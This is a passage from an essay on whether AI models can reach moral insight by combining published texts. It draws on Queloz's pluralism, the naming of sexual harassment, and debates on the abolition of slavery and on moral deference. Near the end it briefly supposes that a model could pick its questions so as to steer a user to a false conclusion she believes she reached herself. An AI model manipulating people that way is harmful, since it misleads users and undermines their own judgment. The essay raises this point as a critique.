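The argument threatens ordinary joins less because its chain is so long. Someone who is 98 per cent sure of each of the 44 comparisons has doubts that add up to 88 per cent, so she can accept transitivity and still be only 12 per cent sure of the conclusion. With only two such comparisons, she should be at least 96 per cent sure of what follows. She therefore has good reason to distrust a model that reaches a strange verdict through dozens of small steps, but much less reason to distrust one that joins two comparisons in which the same considerations matter.

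### Theories that leave no real conflict

Utilitarians and many Kantians reject the pluralist view. For a utilitarian, truthfulness and kindness matter only as far as they contribute to well-being. The nurse should do whichever does more good, and doing so leaves no obligation unmet. Queloz reports that the psychologist Joshua Greene finds utilitarianism attractive for AI partly because it offers one system for weighing values. A Kantian can say that the nurse had only one real obligation, since nobody can be obliged to do the impossible. The other only appeared to be an obligation, or was one that held only as long as nothing more important conflicted with it.

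The philosopher Alan Gewirth went further and argued that people contradict themselves if they deny the supreme principle of morality, which is to respect other people's rights to freedom and well-being as well as your own. In outline, he reasoned that anyone who acts for a purpose needs freedom and well-being to do so, and must therefore claim a right to both. People can claim this right only because they are agents, so they must grant it to every other agent. *Safety without alignment* (2023) proposes using Gewirth's principle to make AI systems safe, and reports that Fuenmayor and Benzmüller checked a formal version of his argument with a theorem prover in 2019. The check supports the logic of that version but doesn't test whether its premises are true. Critics have mostly attacked the step from needing something to having a right to it.

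If one of these theories is true, ethics is systematic, and a model that knew which one was true could infer a great deal. But each theory connects moral truths differently. Suppose a model knows that lying for money is wrong and must work out whether a doctor may lie to comfort a dying man. Utilitarianism will often permit the lie, Kant's own theory forbids it, and no observation will settle which is right. So these theories show that pluralism could be false, but they won't help a model much until people have some reason to choose between them.

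### Pockets of order

Science may not be a single system either. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues that it is a patchwork of models that each work in their own area and don't all rest on physics. Queloz accepts that this could be right but thinks science still has two advantages over ethics. Claims within one discipline mostly fit together, and all the disciplines describe the same material world. Cartwright herself drew the sciences as balloons tied to one landscape, and Queloz sees nothing in ethics that corresponds to that landscape.

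The patchwork view nevertheless weakens his argument as an objection to Swanson's model. For fish oil, Swanson needed only a few reliable connections between two small areas of medicine, even if physics and economics had nothing in common. A similar inference in ethics needs only an equally small area in which moral truths connect reliably.

Such areas probably exist even if pluralists are right, because the conflicts they describe are mostly between different values, and claims about a single value can still support each other. If opening someone's letters invades her privacy, then reading her emails almost certainly does too, since both expose what she meant for one person. We can infer this without deciding whether the police may read the emails to prevent a crime. Such inferences show that there is a reason for or against something, but not how much that reason weighs. Even these inferences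 need care, as the argument about hangings shows, but they avoid the hardest problem that pluralism raises.

Queloz's wording leaves room for this. He calls moral truth "largely" or "partly" asystematic, and says that models will find ethics significantly harder, not that they can learn nothing new about it. He doesn't estimate how much order there is. It might be possible to estimate this by counting how often claims in one area of ethics let readers predict considered judgments in another, although that would measure the order in people's judgments and not necessarily in moral truth.

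### What happens when models meet disagreement

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) compared AI models' judgments with people's on detailed real-life dilemmas. The models agreed well with people on cases where most people agreed, but where people disagreed, the models failed to reflect the range of human judgments and relied on a narrower set of values than people did.

Queloz's argument would lead us to expect something like this, but the study can't confirm it, because it measured agreement with people, and a wide range of opinions may include many mistakes. Prompting the models to consider more values also reduced the gap substantially, which suggests that they had learned about the missing values but weren't using them. That problem is easier to fix than a lack of connections between moral truths.

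*How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) offers a different explanation for the difficulty that Queloz describes. It argues that the way developers build current models makes it hard for them to recombine what they have learned in any subject, including ethics. If so, a better design could help with ethics too, though it couldn't supply connections that moral truths lack. The recent disproof of the unit distance conjecture counts somewhat against this explanation because it combined ideas from separate fields, but one such result doesn't show that models can do this reliably.

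A model can also be useful by showing people a conflict that it cannot resolve. Queloz discusses Kaleido, a system that Sorensen and colleagues published in 2024. Given a situation, such as telling a lie to protect a friend's feelings, it works as follows:

1. It generates 100 values, rights and duties that might apply.
2. It removes the irrelevant ones and those that repeat each other.
3. It scores how relevant each of the rest is, and whether it supports the act, opposes it or could do either.
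4. It writes a short explanation of why each one matters.

Someone who had thought only about honesty might learn from the list that her friend's well-being was also at stake. She can't tell from the relevance scores which matters more. GPT-4 generated Kaleido's training examples, so a high score roughly means that GPT-4 would probably have mentioned the value in that situation.

Joining texts could reveal unnoticed conflicts, which a list of familiar values may not do. In *Explainability Through Systematicity*, another paper from 2025, Queloz says that trying to fit judgments into a system can reveal hidden tensions between them. For example, a hospital might promise patients in one policy that they can withdraw their records from research at any time, and promise in another that researchers will keep every record so that others can check their results. Each policy is reasonable, but a reader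 who compares them learns that the hospital can't always keep both promises. This discovery is useful even if there is no ideal compromise, and a model that smoothed over the conflict to make its answer consistent would hide it. In the debate that followed Queloz's paper on truth, he and the philosopher Muriel Leuenberger discussed this kind of "spurious systematicity".

### Who should decide

Queloz also concludes that if values conflict and no formula ranks them, a person deciding what to do has to judge what matters most to her in that situation. A model might predict her judgment from her past choices, but she would still have to decide whether to act on the prediction. He thinks this is true of all practical decisions, and that conflicts between values make it more important.

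In *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors* (2025), Leuenberger argued that the personal nature of such decisions favours general AI advisers over those that adapt to each user's values, although it might seem to do the opposite. Queloz developed her argument in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors* (2025), but concluded that the lack of system in ethics limits both kinds.

Suppose a woman has to choose between a job abroad and staying near her elderly father. An adviser trained on ten years of her messages might tell her that she has always put her career first. That may be accurate, but she could be asking because she no longer wants to live that way, in which case the advice would push her back towards her old priorities. A general adviser could point out something she had missed, such as the difference between what she owes her father and what she would like to do for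 him, but it could not tell her how much either should count in her decision. This limit matters less for the search for moral insight than for the idea of an AI adviser, because she can learn the distinction from a model and still make the choice herself.

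## Moral knowledge that was never written down, and understanding that cannot be handed over

A model can teach that woman the difference between what she owes her father and what she would like to do for him only because people have written about such things. Nobody can find a moral claim by joining texts if people know one of its premises from experience but have never published it. Even when every premise is in print, someone may accept the conclusion just because a model stated it, without seeing why it is true.

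### How sexual harassment got its name

Carmita Wood worked for eight years in Cornell University's nuclear physics department, where a professor repeatedly made sexual advances to her. She asked for a transfer, didn't get one, and resigned. When she applied for unemployment benefit, the claims investigator asked why she had left. In the writer Susan Brownmiller's account, quoted by BroadAgenda, Wood "was at a loss" to describe what had happened. She finally answered that her reasons were personal, and the state refused her claim.

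In 1975 Wood asked Lin Farley and her consciousness-raising group for help. It was one of many small groups in which women compared their experiences, and every member had experienced something similar. They decided to hold a public meeting about it and needed a name for it. They considered "sexual intimidation" and "sexual coercion", but chose "sexual harassment" because they wanted a term that also covered subtler behaviour.

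The philosopher Miranda Fricker made the case famous in *Epistemic Injustice* (2007). She argues that, besides the professor's behaviour, Wood suffered a second wrong, which Fricker calls hermeneutical injustice. It happens when people can't make sense of their own experience because their society lacks a concept for it, and it lacks the concept because people like them have had little part in shaping its ideas. In the 1960s men held most of the jobs that involved writing laws, news reports and academic papers.

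Swanson found a different kind of gap. Medical researchers had missed the link between fish oil and Raynaud's because there was too much to read. The gaps Fricker describes tend to occur where people have the least access to print, and those people often have the most to report. The record could also mislead, since someone who read every benefit claim in New York State would have wrongly concluded that Wood left her job for personal reasons.

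Some of the material was in print, though. In 1912 a black nurse in the American South published an account of losing a job as a cook because she would not let her employer's husband kiss her. Some of Fricker's critics object that she leaves out the earlier resistance of women of colour. A model trained on everything in print by 1974 might have connected the nurse's story with others like it as possible examples of the same wrong. It could not have determined how common the wrong was, because most women had told only each other or nobody.

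### Joining the concept to discrimination law

In the first court cases, American judges treated harassment as a private matter. One judge put Paulette Barnes's complaint about her supervisor down to an "inharmonious personal relationship", which is close to what Wood had written on her form. In *Sexual Harassment of Working Women* (1979), the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon argued that it was a form of sex discrimination. In outline, she reasoned as follows:

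1. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers to give people worse conditions of employment because of their sex.
2. A woman whose supervisor harasses her has worse conditions of employment, since she must put up with it or risk her job.
3. He treats her this way because she is a woman.
4. Therefore an employer who allows it is discriminating by sex.

Judges had mostly resisted premise 3. They thought a supervisor pursued a particular woman because he was attracted to her, and that this had nothing to do with how the firm treated women. MacKinnon answered that too many women in junior jobs had reported the same treatment for private attraction to explain it. Her answer depended on reports that women had only just begun to collect. Hardly anyone had asked women about harassment before 1975, when Farley's group and its allies surveyed 155 of them. Seventy per cent said they had experienced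 it, though this figure is probably too high for women in general because many of the 155 had come to the public meeting.

The rest of the argument used published law. An appeal court had held in 1971 that a work environment full of ethnic or racial discrimination could violate the 1964 Act. Another appeal court accepted Barnes's claim in 1977, while MacKinnon's argument was still circulating in draft. The Supreme Court recognised sexual harassment as sex discrimination in 1986.

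| Part of the work | What a reader of the published record could have done in 1974 |
|---|---|
| Seeing many women's experiences as one wrong | Guessed at it from scattered accounts that used other words |
| Finding out how common it was | Nothing, because somebody had to ask women |
| Noticing that the 1964 Act might forbid it | All of it, once the concept existed |
| Extending the 1971 ruling from race to sex | All of it, once the concept existed |

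A model today has a fuller record to work from, because people now post accounts of their work and families online that their grandparents would have told only to friends. But a cleaner who could lose her visa by complaining may still write nothing. A model could also ask people directly, as the chatbot behind the moral graph did. Their answers might supply the missing premise, but the discovery would then depend as much on them as on what the model had read.

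### Elizabeth Anderson on the abolition of slavery

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson thinks unwritten experience matters to moral progress in general. In *Learning From History with Elizabeth Anderson* (2018), a podcast interview from the Prindle Institute for Ethics, she says that moral principles are those everyone could agree to live by. Whether people could agree to a principle is partly a factual question, and philosophers are too few and too unusual to answer it for everyone. She argues that societies learn the answer through protest and "experiments in living", in which people try out new rules and see whether they can accept the results.

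Her example of what goes wrong without this is the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French philosopher who opposed slavery. Condorcet wanted women to have equal rights immediately, because denying them equality violated their rights. He admitted that slavery also violated the rights of slaves, but proposed to free most of them only after decades, to avoid ruining their owners. Anderson attributes the difference to bias. She is probably right, but this inconsistency was visible in print, and a reader who compared the two proposals could have asked why the same premise led to such different timetables.

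Anderson's best evidence is what slaves did. Slaveholders in the American South wrote volumes claiming that their slaves were happier than wage workers in the North. Yet slaves kept escaping to the North, and free workers did not move south to become slaves. Some of this evidence was also in print, because slaveholders advertised rewards for runaways in newspapers, often identifying them by scars and brands. For *American Slavery As It Is* (1839), Theodore Weld and the sisters Angelina and Sarah Grimké searched thousands of southern newspapers for such notices. Comparing the notices with the slaveholders' essays required only a library, but the notices existed only because slaves had run away.

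Experiments in living are harder to replace with reading. *The Quest for Free Labor* (Anderson, 2014) examines how Haiti, Jamaica and the United States organised work after slavery. Anderson concludes that freed people won more freedom by contesting the terms of their work than many white abolitionists' arguments would have given them. For example, Britain's Abolition Act of 1833 required most freed adults to keep working for their former owners as unpaid "apprentices" for up to six years. Freed people in the Caribbean protested that they had done the same work all their lives and needed no training. The system ended in 1838, two years before field workers' terms were due to end.

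The result of such an experiment is not easy to interpret. Emmer's *The Big Disappointment* reports that the average income of former slaves in the Caribbean did not improve as many people had hoped, which dismayed the abolitionists. Someone who judged emancipation by income might therefore call it a failure, but someone who asked the former slaves whether they wanted to return to slavery would not. Choosing between these measures requires a normative premise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a similar doubt about pragmatic naturalism, a related approach that treats moral knowledge mainly as knowing how to live well together. The approach's idea of moral truth may not be enough for genuine moral knowledge.

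Protest is also uncertain evidence. Anderson says that when hundreds of thousands of people organise against slavery, this is very strong evidence that slavery isn't a rule everyone could accept. About 390,000 people signed petitions against the slave trade in 1792, but in 1780 some 44,000 had signed one asking Parliament to restore legal penalties on Catholics. The value of a protest as evidence seems to depend on who is protesting and about what, since slaves were objecting to what other people did to them. The method also offers little to those who can't protest, such as crabs, which gained legal recognition in Britain through a review of scientific papers.

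### Whether the arguments only lacked an audience

According to a rival to Anderson's account, people had the arguments against slavery long before the British campaign began in 1787 but didn't act on them. Jean Bodin called for abolition in the 1570s, according to The Open University. Cambridge Papers' *The abolition of the slave trade* quotes the seventeenth-century minister Richard Baxter, who called slave traders "fitter to be called devils than Christians", and notes that Samuel Sewall published America's first antislavery tract in 1700. Even so, most Christians of the time accepted slavery.

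The historian Christopher Leslie Brown, in *Making Sense of Moral Change*, argues that it took little insight to see that slavery was wrong. In the 1770s, American patriots blamed British merchants for it and the British blamed American planters, which suggests that both sides knew it deserved blame. They lacked a reason to act, and in his view the American Revolution made a movement possible by turning slavery into a political issue. Much of the campaign then consisted of making people look at what they already knew. Its best-known image was a diagram of the slave ship Brookes with 454 people packed into the hold.

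Some of the intellectual work combined separate published sources in the way Swanson described. One traditional defence of slavery held that slaves were captives from just wars, whose captors had spared their lives. In 1771 the Quaker teacher Anthony Benezet published a book that set passages from lawyers and philosophers beside reports from travellers and traders in West Africa, which described kidnapping and wars fought to obtain slaves. Together, these sources refuted the defence. But the organised British campaign did not begin until sixteen years later, so finding the hidden refutation was not enough.

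If the arguments lacked only an audience, writings from before 1780 should already contain the campaign's main moral claims, and most people who read them should have agreed even if they did nothing. If Anderson is right, some claims should first appear in print after revolts and protests, and many people who knew the old arguments should have changed their minds only after encountering such resistance. Historians could test the two accounts by dating each claim in the pamphlets and by comparing the letters and diaries of readers who had and had not encountered resistance. They would need these private writings because a revolt can also end slavery by making it expensive, and a politician would then change his vote without changing the moral views in his letters.

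Individual cases point both ways. John Newton, who wrote "Amazing Grace", had captained a slave ship. Rouse notes in *John Newton (1725–1807)* that he left the trade more than thirty years before the abolition committee was formed. He had seen more of it than any pamphlet could show him, but according to the University of Bath's *Movements must be built from the bottom up*, he came to look back on it with horror only when the movement had begun. Perhaps the campaign taught him that the trade was wrong, or gave him the courage to say so. William Brisbane, a South Carolina slaveholder whom Anderson herself discusses, is an example on the other side. In 1835 an argument in a textbook shook his belief in slavery, and he later freed people he had owned.

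Timing does not settle the matter either. About a hundred petitions against the slave trade reached Parliament in 1788, three years before the Haitian Revolution began. Yet Public Books' *How Haiti Destroyed Slavery and Led the Way to Freedom* claims that white opinion changed drastically and effectively only after the revolution, which ended in 1804.

Each account is probably right about a different question. Many writers had already said that slavery was wrong, and what was mainly missing was people willing to act on that claim. It was much less clear what freedom should involve. Brown says that the abolitionists never really asked enslaved people what they wanted, and that nearly all abolitionists expected freed people to go on working much as before. A model that had read every antislavery book of 1780 could have made an excellent case for abolition, but it would probably have recommended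 something like apprenticeship.

### Knowing that an act is wrong and understanding why

The philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who enjoys eating meat. A friend she has good reason to trust tells her that eating meat is wrong, and Eleanor believes it without thinking any further. If the friend is right, Eleanor may now know that eating meat is wrong, but she doesn't understand why. Many people feel that something is missing, although they would see nothing odd in her taking the friend's word about a train time.

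Hills treats understanding as a set of abilities. Someone who understands why an act is wrong can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in her own words, and draw the right conclusion about similar cases for herself. Eleanor can do none of this, so she would have to ask her friend whether it is wrong to eat oysters.

*Rage against the authority machines* (Landes, Voinea and Uszkai, 2024) applies this distinction to AI systems that give moral advice, and collects several reasons against simply deferring to them. One is Hills's point about new cases. Another, from Iskra Fileva, is that working out what is right is a shared task, so people who always defer leave their part of it to others. A third, from virtue ethics, is that good character takes practice, as playing an instrument does.

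Paulina Sliwa defends moral deference by pointing out that people take moral advice all the time. A father who suspects he favours one of his sons would be wise to ask his sister whether he is being fair, and to believe her even if he can't see it himself. Sarah McGrath suggests that moral deference seems odd mainly because we have no independent way to check an adviser's record. If so, a moral expert with a proven record would deserve the same trust as a good doctor.

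It also matters whose interests are at stake. If Eleanor stops eating meat, the animals benefit just as much whether or not she understands why. A person with strong reason to think she is about to harm someone should stop first and work out the explanation later. Hills can accept this, because understanding can be valuable, as she claims, without being the only thing that counts.

### Insight or testimony

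Suppose a model tells a head teacher that her school should stop making pupils who get free lunches stand in a separate queue. It combined a philosopher's argument that institutions should not humiliate the people they help with a study that found pupils skipped lunch to avoid such a queue. If the model gives her only its conclusion, she has its testimony but may not understand why the queue is wrong. She may abolish the queue and then, next term, single out the same pupils by giving them a differently coloured form for the school trip.

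She can ask the model again, but only if she notices that there is a question. If the model were right 95 per cent of the time and she were right 80 per cent of the time, she would make fewer mistakes by deferring on every question she asked. But a coloured form will not prompt her to consult a model unless she already understands what was wrong with the queue. Landes and colleagues add that a user who relies on verdicts will be no better off than before if the system stops working, and may have lost some skill in the meantime. They compare this to drivers learning less about the roads when they follow navigation apps. They report no experiment on moral skill, so the loss is a reasonable guess.

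They distinguish "authority machines", which issue verdicts for people to follow, from "inspiration machines", which get people to think a question through. In their example, if Rahij tells Sonja that it is raining, her belief depends on his reliability, but if he points at the window, she sees the rain for herself. A remark can work like pointing even when the speaker doesn't mean it. Rahij always jokes that Sonja, a biologist, has got the statistics wrong in her latest paper. One day the joke makes her think back over her analysis, and she finds a real mistake.

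A model need not believe what it produces or be a moral expert to give its reader insight, as long as the reader can see for herself that the reasons are good. Landes and colleagues prefer "Socratic" systems, which ask questions and point out contradictions, to systems that apply values the user has entered in advance. But phrasing alone does not determine whether a system gets someone to think. "Are you sure you want the steak?" can be an order, and a flat assertion can start someone thinking if she treats it as something to argue with.

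The comparison with the window has a weakness, because people often find bad arguments convincing, while Sonja can hardly look out and see rain that isn't there. Someone who reasons for herself instead of relying on the model's authority can still pick up its mistakes. By choosing its questions carefully, a model could lead her to a false conclusion that she felt she had reached by herself, and she might then hold it more firmly than a verdict from the model.

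Showing the sources and steps helps because it divides one act of trust into several smaller ones. The head teacher can take the study's finding on trust, as she would any other research, or read the study to check that the model hasn't exaggerated it. She can test whether the conclusion follows. She has to judge the premise about humiliation for herself, and that premise also explains what is wrong with the coloured form. She should also make sure the sources exist. Landes and colleagues mention users who let AI write their legal briefs and filed them without checking.

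Even when an AI gives its reasons, a busy reader may glance at them, find them impressive and accept the verdict as testimony. If an argument ran to hundreds of pages, perhaps nobody could follow it, and people could only trust it or ignore it.

Hills's list of abilities suggests a way to measure the difference. Researchers could give one group of people a model's verdicts, a second group the verdicts with reasons and sources, and a third only questions. Each group would later consider new cases without the model. Some cases would look different from the original, but the same reason would apply, as with the coloured form. Others would look similar, but the reason would not apply, as with a separate queue for pupils with nut allergies who are happy to use it. A group that could tell the cases apart would have understood the reason, even if it was a bad one, so the researchers would need to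 know only which cases the reason covers, not the moral truth.

Even a full explanation can't give readers an experience they haven't had. The women in Farley's group recognised the description of harassment at once because each had a case of her own in mind. A manager who has never been harassed may follow MacKinnon's argument, agree with it, and still not notice what is happening in his own office. Elzinga (2018) says that people before the 1970s lacked the "conceptual skills" for making sense of harassment. People usually acquire skills by practice, so the manager would probably learn more from twenty women's accounts of their working days than from a longer argument.
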